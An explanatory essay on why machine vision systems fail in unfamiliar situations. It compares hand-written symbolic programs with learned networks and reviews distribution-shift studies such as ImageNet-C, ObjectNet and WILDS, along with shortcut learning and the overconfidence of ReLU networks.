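# Why machine vision fails in new situations, and whether symbolic reasoning would help

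## Two ways to build machine vision, and what counts as a new situation

A machine vision program takes an image or video and produces a description of the scene or a decision about how to act in it. Factories use machine vision to inspect parts, hospitals to screen X-rays, and car makers to steer cars. Since the 1960s, people have built these programs in two ways. In one, programmers write stored models and explicit rules that describe what objects look like and how to find them. In the other, they collect images labeled with the right answers and have a computer adjust a large neural network until its answers mostly match the labels.

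Most vision systems in use today learn from examples. They can be very reliable on common scenes and still fail on a scene unlike any in their examples. Some researchers hold that explicit rules, or symbolic reasoning, would fix this. The first vision programs consisted almost entirely of such rules, and they also failed on unfamiliar scenes.

### Programs written by hand

This line of work begins with Roberts's MIT doctoral thesis in electrical engineering, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). It dealt with plain, flat-sided solids on a flat surface, a setting researchers later called the blocks world. Mackworth (1976) described the method in *Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems*. One program turned a photograph into a line drawing. A second program interpreted the drawing using three stored solids (a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism), which it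 could stretch, rotate, shift and join face to face.

Trying every arrangement of the three solids from every direction would have taken too long, so the program chose a candidate solid from the pattern of regions around a corner, which stays the same over a wide range of viewpoints. It then paired at least four corners in the drawing with corners of the solid, calculated the transformation that would line them up, and measured the remaining mismatch. If the mismatch was too large, it dropped the candidate and kept searching. Otherwise it deleted the lines that the solid accounted for and started again on the rest. To calculate the distance to the object, it also assumed that the lowest face rested on the ground.

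The program could not handle objects that could not be built from the three solids, and it also failed on some that looked as if they could be. Mackworth gave two examples, both concave rectangular objects, that the program, "contrary to expectation", could not interpret.

Adolfo Guzman's 1968 program SEE used rules about the junctions where lines meet instead of stored solids. A junction of a certain shape counted as evidence that two neighbouring regions belonged to the same body. Some of the rules depended on which region was the background, and Mackworth pointed out that placing one more block behind the scene would invalidate them. Whenever somebody found a drawing that broke a rule, Guzman changed the rule or added another. Mackworth took this constant patching as a sign of a basic flaw in the design, which was that SEE drew conclusions about solid bodies from local patterns of lines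 without first determining what each line depicted. David Huffman and Maxwell Clowes's method included this step and avoided several of SEE's errors, but it needed a catalogue of possible corners. When David Waltz extended the method to cover shadows and cracks, the number of possible labels for a line rose from 4 to 53 and the catalogue grew to 3,256 entries, though it covered only flat-sided objects lit by a single lamp.

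*The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks and colleagues, 1979) describes a system that separated knowledge of objects from the machinery that used it. A user described an object, or a whole class of objects, in a modelling language. Rules then predicted how the object should appear from a given viewpoint, and a matcher searched the image for that appearance. *Model-Based Three-Dimensional Interpretations of Two-Dimensional Images* (Brooks, 1983) derived the predictions from three-dimensional geometry, which set ACRONYM apart. *Computational Strategies for Object Recognition* (Suetens, Fua and Hanson, 1992) summarises a 1982 critique by Thomas Binford, one of ACRONYM's makers. Binford complained that the other systems stored pictures of specific objects from particular viewpoints, which confined them to restricted scenes. He also complained that segmentation, the step that divides an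 image into regions, performed poorly nearly everywhere. ACRONYM's matcher also ran on preprocessed images, so its results still depended on the quality of the preprocessing, even with good geometry.

The VISIONS project at the University of Massachusetts worked with ordinary colour photographs of houses and roads. *The Schema System* (Draper, Collins and colleagues, 1989) describes its later form, in which each class of object had a small program, called a schema, that contained a description of the object and a strategy for finding it. General routines first divided the image into a few hundred regions and some thousands of lines. The road schema could then look for a region with the colour and texture of a road, in the lower part of the picture, between two converging lines. Schemas recorded their guesses in a shared data store, and one guess could lead to another. For instance, finding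 a road was a reason to look for telephone poles.

The 1989 results cover seven images, four of roads and three of houses. In one road scene the region-finding routine broke the road into fragments where it ran into shadow and lost the centre line there altogether, while a line-tracing routine kept it. The designers had to know such things and write them into the schemas. (One component did estimate typical colours and textures from hand-labelled training images, so the system was not purely hand-written.)

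In *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, three of the system's builders, Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996), describe what went wrong. The system modelled houses as having windows, and windows as having shutters. When they came across a picture of a house without shutters, they loosened the rule, but the looser rule produced more false matches. Viewpoint caused the same trouble. A window looks like a rectangle from straight ahead and a trapezoid from one side, and it can look like any four-sided figure if the camera position is unrestricted, so a rule that covers every view of a window excludes very little. Building a knowledge base was also laborious. One covering about twenty objects in road scenes took one and a half person-months, with no guarantee that its strategies were adequate.

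Draper and colleagues attributed the whole field's successes to a "small world assumption". When there are few objects and tight constraints on them, somebody can write a nearly complete description of the world. As the domain widens, the knowledge base grows and each constraint in it weakens. They blamed the approach's problems on immature image-processing routines and the lack of a good theory of which routine to run when, and they expected progress in three-dimensional vision to revive the use of hand-written knowledge. That forecast did badly, since the field turned to learning instead, but the shutters example doesn't depend on it.

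Robots of the period also depended on a world their makers had arranged. Brooks (1991) notes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Shakey at SRI, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse all worked in mostly static surroundings that people had prepared to some degree. Only the sun moved in the CART's surroundings, but over a long run the shifting shadows caused errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, and it failed.

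### Networks fitted to examples

In the learned approach, the computer learns what a house looks like from labelled images, without anyone writing down a description. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list. Training starts with weights that are close to random. The computer runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss for each, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The computer then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the average loss on the batch. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process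 with the next batch, going through the whole collection many times.

Training reduces the average error over all the training images, so a kind of scene that appears in one image in ten thousand has one ten-thousandth of the weight in that average.

The approach won over the field in 2012, at an annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. Entries were trained on about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, then had to label images they had not seen. An entry got an image wrong if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights. Their entry, which combined several such networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features.

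Three years later the error rate fell below a human one. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research announced 4.94% in February 2015, and a deeper network from the same group reached 3.57% later that year. The human figure, 5.1%, came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second volunteer, with less practice and a smaller sample, got 12.0%. The categories include over a hundred breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart for people who don't know dogs. The result shows only that the networks made fewer mistakes than one trained person when sorting ImageNet-type photographs into the ImageNet categories. The test images came from the same source as the training images.

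### Average error, and how far it carries

That last condition has an exact form. Let P be the training distribution, meaning the mix of situations, with their frequencies, that the training examples come from. Let x stand for an image, y for its correct answer and f for the trained system, and let L be 1 when f(x) is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then the average error on the training distribution is

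R(f, P) = the average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P.

For some other mix of situations Q, say the streets of a different country in winter, the average error is

R(f, Q) = the average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from Q.

Developers measure or closely estimate the first quantity by testing the system on labelled images held back from training. The assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., justifies expecting the same error in later use. "Identically distributed" means that every example, including those the system will process in use, comes from the same P. "Independent" means that no example affects which others turn up.

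Under that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error on n fresh test images differs from R(f, P) by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 50,000 test images, the chance of being off by more than one percentage point is below one in ten thousand. This guarantee wouldn't apply to 50,000 consecutive frames from one car journey, because neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. The inequality also covers only the average error under P, so it gives no bound on R(f, Q) or on the error within a rare kind of scene.

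The two averages can be far apart. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is strange and the rest are ordinary, and that a system errs on 0.1% of the ordinary scenes and on every strange one. Its average error on P is about 0.2%. In a place where one scene in five is strange, the same system's average error is about 20%.

The mildest way for Q to differ from P is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In principle, a developer can correct for this during training by multiplying the loss on each image x by q(x)/p(x), its frequency in Q divided by its frequency in P. This gives more weight to images that are more common in Q, so the average loss over P becomes the average over Q. The correction fails for images that Q produces but P never does, because p(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. An image that P would produce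 rarely or never is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The training data alone don't determine whether the system gets such an image right, because that depends on how the network happens to extend what it fitted on other images.

### Four kinds of new situation

"Out-of-distribution" lumps together situations that have little in common. Four are worth keeping apart.

A stop sign half covered in wet snow is a simple example of covariate shift. The object is familiar and the correct label is still "stop sign". Only its appearance has changed, as it did for the CART when the shadows moved.

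A scene can be new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way, such as an upright piano in the middle lane of a motorway. The training images may include thousands of pianos and thousands of motorways but no picture of the two together. The correct labels have not changed, so this too is covariate shift, but collecting more data is much less likely to solve it. A thousand kinds of object in a hundred kinds of place already make 100,000 pairs, before counting scenes with three things in them. A recogniser may also have come to rely on an object's usual surroundings, such as grass for "cow". Grass is then a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

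A situation can be new because it contains a new kind of object. For example, a camera might film someone riding a motorised unicycle, though its makers fixed their list of labels before anyone sold one. A classifier that has to choose among 1,000 labels will still return one of them, even though none is correct.

Suppose a car is waiting in the right-hand lane at a red light, with nobody on the crossing. In most of the United States, the driver may turn right after stopping. In New York City, the driver must wait unless a sign permits the turn. Images of the two scenes can be identical, but the correct decision differs. This is not covariate shift, which requires the correct output for a given image to stay the same. Better recognition cannot help, because the image does not show which rule applies.

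These kinds of new situation overlap. A house without shutters, for example, could count as a changed appearance or as a new combination of parts. The distinction still matters in practice because the right remedy depends on what has changed. Training on ten thousand photographs of snow-covered signs should help with snow, but it will not teach the system a name for the motorised wheel. A novelty detector, a component that flags inputs unlike the training data, has a fair chance of flagging the wheel but almost no chance of flagging the New York junction, which looks like every other junction. Labelled pictures of the wheel would add a category to the system but would not change its turning decisions.

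### What a symbolic program adds

A symbolic program is a set of explicit rules over named concepts, which a computer executes exactly. For a driver who wants to turn right, a toy version could be:

1. If "crossing clear" is false, answer "wait".
2. If "red light" is true and "turn on red allowed" is false, answer "wait".
3. Otherwise, answer "stop if the light is red, then turn".

The reader can run this by hand, taking the lines in order and stopping at the first one that applies. Outside New York, with a red light and an empty crossing, lines 1 and 2 do not apply, and line 3 permits the turn. When the car enters the city, "turn on red allowed" is set to false, so line 2 applies and the car waits. Changing that one value handles a known scene that calls for a new decision, at every junction in the city, with no new photographs or retraining. An end-to-end system, in which a single trained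 network maps the image straight to the action, has no such value to change. Its developers would have to add the location as an input and then train the network on examples from both places.

A symbolic program needs some way to decide whether "red light" is true. In the 1980s, more hand-written code did this. In a hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system, a learned recogniser (a neural network) reports which concepts are true, and the symbolic program works out the answer from them. The link between a concept's name and the image content that triggers it is called the concept's grounding, and the rules are only as reliable as that link. Suppose wet snow covers the lamp at the New York junction and the recogniser reports "red light" as false. Line 2 then no longer applies, line 3 permits the turn, and the car goes through a red light even though the program applied its rules correctly.

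The rules may also fail to cover a situation. Suppose the snow has melted, the light is green, the crossing is empty, and a police officer in the middle of the junction holds up a hand. The recogniser may well have a concept for police officers, but no line in the rules mentions them, so the car follows line 3 and turns. Somebody has to think of the officer and write a fourth line, much as somebody in Massachusetts had to think again about shutters.

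## Tests on unfamiliar images, 2011 to 2021

Between 2011 and 2021, several groups tested trained vision systems on labelled images from outside the systems' training distribution. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes by half. Models trained on web-scale image collections have since greatly improved on the scores below for most of these tests, and some match people on distorted images.

### The same objects in another collection

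By 2011 researchers could choose among a dozen popular image collections, most of them meant to sample the visual world as broadly as possible. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. With 1,000 training images from each of 12 collections, it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. On pictures from five collections cropped to show only a car, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for chance. Side views were strongly overrepresented in Caltech-101, as were racing cars in ImageNet.

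The two then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six. They scored it by average precision, which reaches 100 when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. A high score on the training collection did not predict a high score elsewhere. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that collection and 26.7 on the others, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC scored 35.2 and 32.6. The classifiers applied simpler learning methods than deep networks to hand-designed image features, so the problem is older than deep learning.

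For "person", a classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on other collections (33.9) than on ImageNet itself (20.7), apparently because some of the other collections contained easier pictures. A change in score between two collections can therefore reflect a difference in difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. It can also reflect disagreement about labels, since one collection's "grass" may be another's "lawn". A drop can be attributed to unfamiliarity only if the comparison rules out these other causes.

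### The same task in another place

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it, so no photographer chooses the shot and the background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal or no animal. They trained a network on images from ten locations and tested it in two ways. One test used the same ten locations on different days, with training and test days alternating so that a change of season could not distort the result. The other used nine locations that were not in the training data. All 20 cameras were in one region, so the species were largely the same across locations.

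The network, which had already been trained on ImageNet, mislabelled 19.06% of the animal pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate for new locations was still more than twice as high. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

Adding more training pictures from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new locations. When Beery and colleagues used a quarter, half and then all of the training pictures per location, accuracy on cropped images from new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. They estimated that it would take 10,000 examples of a species to get the error at new locations as low as 500 examples got it at familiar ones.

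The networks had learned to find an animal at a new location much better than they had learned to tell a bobcat from a cat there. A detector, which draws a box around the animal without having to name it, scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones. When it could use the most confident frame from each burst of pictures, it scored about 85 at both. *WildIng* (2026) combines the same images with pictures from the Serengeti to study shifts between continents.

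Moving to a new hospital can lower a network's performance, much as moving to a new camera location can. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained and tested pneumonia detectors on about 158,000 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It therefore ranked about 7% of pairs wrongly on the familiar sources and over 18% on the Indiana X-rays.

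The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the NIH, so a network could do well on the combined data partly by recognising the hospital rather than signs of disease in the lungs. However, performance was significantly worse at the outside hospital in only three of the five comparisons.

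Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues collected cases like these in *WILDS* (2021), a set of ten datasets, several without images, built around shifts between training and test data that occur in practice. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Training patches come from three hospitals and test patches from another. Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. The test-hospital accuracy varied by several points when the team repeated the training from a different random start.

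In another of the datasets, a network identifies from a satellite image how a building or piece of land is used. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, but in the worst region, Africa, it was 32.3%, which shows that an average can hide a local failure in shifted data as well as in ordinary data.

### One change at a time

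When a model is used in a new hospital, the scanner, the patients and the staff's habits all change at once. Other researchers used less realistic tests to find out which changes cause failures.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, changed only an object's position and orientation. They used detailed 3D models of 30 things found in or near traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered each against a plain background. To check that the renderings were realistic enough, they first showed the classifier ordinary views. It classified 83% correctly, slightly more than for real ImageNet photographs. They then placed the objects at random angles and distances. For the median object, the classifier was right 3.09% of the time, hence the often repeated figure of 97% of poses misclassified. Tilting an object about eight degrees from a correctly classified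 pose could be enough to make the classifier fail.

An error rate of 97% would not occur on a road, because the random poses include buses on their roofs and buses so far away that they look tiny. The figure shows that recognition was reliable only in a small range of poses, but it doesn't measure how often traffic falls outside that range. A more worrying result came when Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network with odd poses of the same 30 objects. Its median error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so training on many views of one fire truck did very little to help the network recognize another.

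Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, left the objects alone and spoiled the pictures. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, among them motion blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these particular corruptions, though they allow training on other distortions. Since some corruptions do more harm than others, the score for each is relative to AlexNet, the network that won in 2012:

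corruption error = (the network's error rates added up over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates added up over the five severities)

Multiplying by 100 and averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7, meaning that it made roughly 77% as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. On clean pictures it made 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost a good part of its lead when pictures were corrupted. It kept nearly all of the lead under changes of brightness, with a score of 57, but little of it behind simulated frosted glass, with a score of 89. Blur of that kind destroys fine texture, which these networks turned out to rely on heavily. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed between the two networks, even though accuracy on clean pictures had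 improved greatly.

All the corruptions in ImageNet-C can occur in ordinary photography, whereas adversarial examples come from a search for a very small change to an image, within a size limit, that makes a particular network give a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is therefore accuracy under the worst small change the search can find, while robustness to novel situations is average accuracy over changes that occur whether or not anybody is trying to fool the network. The odd-pose experiment is a borderline case. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as an attack that uses the network's weights to find a bad pose. Alcorn and colleagues did run such searches, but the 3.09% figure came from random poses. Defences against attacks only sometimes help with other kinds of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence made predictions steadier under common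 disturbances, even though attackers had already beaten it. Another defence did not improve accuracy on a newly collected set of small photographs.

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues went back to real photographs, but told the photographers how to take them. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. Software chose at random which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object and whether to shoot from above, from the side or at an angle. The workers never saw an example of the object, because it might have steered them towards a typical chair or teapot. The team discarded about half of the pictures, which left 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. ImageNet has labels for 113 of these kinds, so any network trained on ImageNet can be tested on those without further training.

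The team tested six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018. Each scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 kinds of object. In a preliminary test, seven annotators were about 95% accurate on the ObjectNet photographs. The team could trace part of the networks' drop to the rotation, room and viewpoint specified in the instructions. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by 15 each for room and viewpoint. On photographs with only favourable settings, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level.

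Part of the gap arose because ImageNet networks give each picture only one label, even when it shows other things, such as the kitchen around a banana. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports a reanalysis in which cropping the picture to the object raised accuracy by about 10 points over the original results. In a later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points when the same code processed both full and cropped pictures. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. But adding 25 points to the best original scores would still have left 15 to 20 points of the original 40-to-45-point gap. Cropping also requires someone to find the object first.

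### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In all of these tests, researchers had deliberately changed something about the pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, instead tried to collect new pictures of the same kind as the originals. They suspected that years of competition on the same test images had led researchers to tune their networks to those images. To check, they repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and asked paid workers the same kind of question about them. For each image they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed a given category. They then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

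Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point of the drop. Tuning to the old test was also an unlikely explanation, because it should have hurt the newest networks most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and networks with higher scores on the old test lost slightly less.

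The remaining possible explanation was the choice of images. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, with stricter rules about how many workers had to agree on each image. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below that on the original test set when at least 70% of workers had to have selected each image, and 2.1 points above it when only the images with the most agreement were used. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three new sets, even though all of them contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

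In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers judged each new image, so its measured selection frequency was noisy. If most photographs in the pool are rather unclear, one selected by seven out of ten workers is more likely to be an unclear photograph that scored too high by chance than a clear one that scored too low. Matching on the noisy frequency therefore filled the new test with images that were harder than their counterparts in the old one. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

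That correction weakens the claim that networks fail on a faithful copy of their own test, because the copy differed slightly from the original. But it doesn't affect the 14-point spread. If a small change in how workers pick photographs can change accuracy that much, then a reported accuracy like 83% depends on the selection procedure as well as the network, and someone who plans to use the network on other images can't assume it will be as accurate.

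### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on the new test against its accuracy on the old one, and the points fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. They offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty and every network a skill, and let the chance of a right answer depend only on skill minus difficulty. If the second test has harder images on average, every network does worse on it, but the networks stay in the same order. When difficulties follow a bell curve, the two accuracies lie exactly on a line after a transformation called the probit, which replaces each accuracy by the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left.

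The probit transformation matters when judging whether a smaller accuracy gap between two tests is progress. Suppose the second test is harder by 0.35 probit units for every network. A network with 76% accuracy on the first test then gets about 64% on the second, a loss of 12 points. A network with 90% gets about 82%, a loss of 8. The more accurate network loses fewer points from the same shift because fewer of its correct answers were borderline.

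Rohan Taori, Achal Dave and colleagues looked for networks that escape the line, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. To separate real robustness from the benefit of being a better classifier overall, they defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary test

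The line comes from standard models, without any special measures for robustness. Two invented networks illustrate the calculation with the ImageNet line above. Network A scores 80% on the old test and 72% on the new one. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so A has an effective robustness of +3.4 points. Network B scores 85% and 74%. The line predicts 1.11 × 85 − 20.2 = 74.15%, so B has an effective robustness of −0.15 points, or practically none. B is still the better choice for the new images because it gets more of them right. But A does better on them than its accuracy on the old test predicts, so a researcher looking for ways to make networks robust should study A.

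Very few real models looked like A. Most training methods proposed for robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, and success on artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of success on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases but was far from closing the gap.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to satellite images, camera traps and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The correlation was again strong, across different network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. Work that raised ordinary accuracy therefore also raised accuracy on shifted data. But the line relating the two accuracies depends on the shift, and fitting it takes labelled pictures from the new setting, so nobody can predict from a network's ImageNet accuracy how it will do at a hospital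 where no network has been tested.

The correlation sometimes weakens or even reverses. Miller and colleagues reported that it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, the tumour patches, where networks with similar accuracy at the training hospitals could differ widely at the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Damien Teney and colleagues trained many models in a way that pushed them to rely on different features. On several datasets, including Camelyon17, they found ranges in which the models that did better on ordinary data did worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies may have missed this pattern because standard training had made the models in those studies too similar.

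*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), by Amartya Sanyal and colleagues, describes one way that models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy on shifted data, meaning data that differs from what they were trained on. If some training labels are wrong and the images contain plenty of irrelevant detail, a network can use that detail to memorise the wrong labels. In the experiments, this could leave ordinary accuracy high while accuracy on shifted data fell. A developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score may therefore pick the one that will do worst at a new hospital.

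## Why learned recognisers fail outside their training data

Researchers have several explanations for these drops in accuracy, and more than one can apply to the same failure. The explanations concern the cues a network picks up from its training images, its confidence on strange inputs, and events so rare that no collection of images includes them.

### Cues that work only in the training data

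In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the team moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it follows.

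In that example the shape was as reliable as the position. A shortcut can also be the better cue. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of cow and camel pictures. In 95% of them the background is the usual one, grass for a cow and sand for a camel. The animal's shape points to the right answer in only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If the two cues go wrong independently, the pictures divide as follows:

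- both cues right: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%
- only the background right: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%
- only the shape right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%
- both wrong: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

When the background and the shape indicate different animals, the background is right about twice as often. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore to always follow the background, which gives 95% accuracy. Using the shape as well cannot improve on that. If the backgrounds are then swapped, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule is right only 5% of the time. A rule that followed the shape would still be right 90% of the time, but training for the lowest average error favours the background rule, because the shape rule made twice as many errors on the training pictures.

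A shortcut can also lie in the object itself. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Of the human answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

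The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed the shape 81% of the time. It had the same design as before, so the preference for texture was not built into the design. In ordinary ImageNet pictures, small patches of texture are often enough to identify the label. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of the pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on repainted pictures, the scores fell to 10.0% and 79.0%.

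The network trained on repainted pictures also handled nearly all the distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tried better, though not blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a network trained on those pictures. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on ordinary ones alone, brought accuracy to 76.7%. The experiment doesn't prove that relying on shape made the network robust, because repainting also exposed it to a far greater variety of colours and surfaces.

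The main weakness of the shortcut explanation is that people usually identify a shortcut only after it has failed. Cows do usually stand on grass, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, so whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where someone uses the network. A developer can't list in advance all the cues that might fail. Some failures also fit the explanation poorly. The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested recognised most objects from ordinary angles against a plain background, but failed when they turned the objects without changing the background.

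### Equal scores, different networks

Now suppose that every training picture shows the animal clearly and in its usual surroundings. The shape rule and the background rule both score 100%, so the data favour neither. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on ordinary data. Which of these models it returns depends on arbitrary factors, such as the random starting weights.

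To measure how much chance in training matters, researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A network's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the distorted ones.

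A larger network, first trained on about 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet in 30 separate runs, was much more accurate than the smaller network on the distorted pictures, but its accuracy still varied between runs. On low-contrast pictures, the standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies gave about equally trustworthy probabilities on the four familiar types of camera, but one was clearly more trustworthy than the other on the fifth. A hospital with only the familiar types would have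 had no reason to prefer either copy until it bought the new one.

Underspecification leaves most of the drop in accuracy unexplained, though. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual rooms, the 50 networks had an average accuracy of 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Since they all did about equally badly, most of the loss must come from something they had in common. However, changing the random seed is a mild test of how much networks can vary. Teney and colleagues got much more varied results from the same data by pushing their models to rely on different features.

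### High confidence on strange inputs

A network's errors outside its training data would do less harm if its confidence also dropped, because the system could then stop or ask a person. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network can be highly confident even on inputs extremely far from its training data.

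A ReLU network applies the function max(0, t) between its layers, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every label is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor moves the input along a straight line. A straight line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each label's score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows, and for almost any input the top label's lead over the others grows without limit.

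The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for one label by the sum of e^score over all labels. If there are two labels and the lead of the first equals α, its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−α))

which is 73% for α = 1, 99.3% for α = 5 and 99.995% for α = 10. Moving further from the training data therefore makes the network more certain. The proof only requires that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way within a region, which practically never happens in a trained network.

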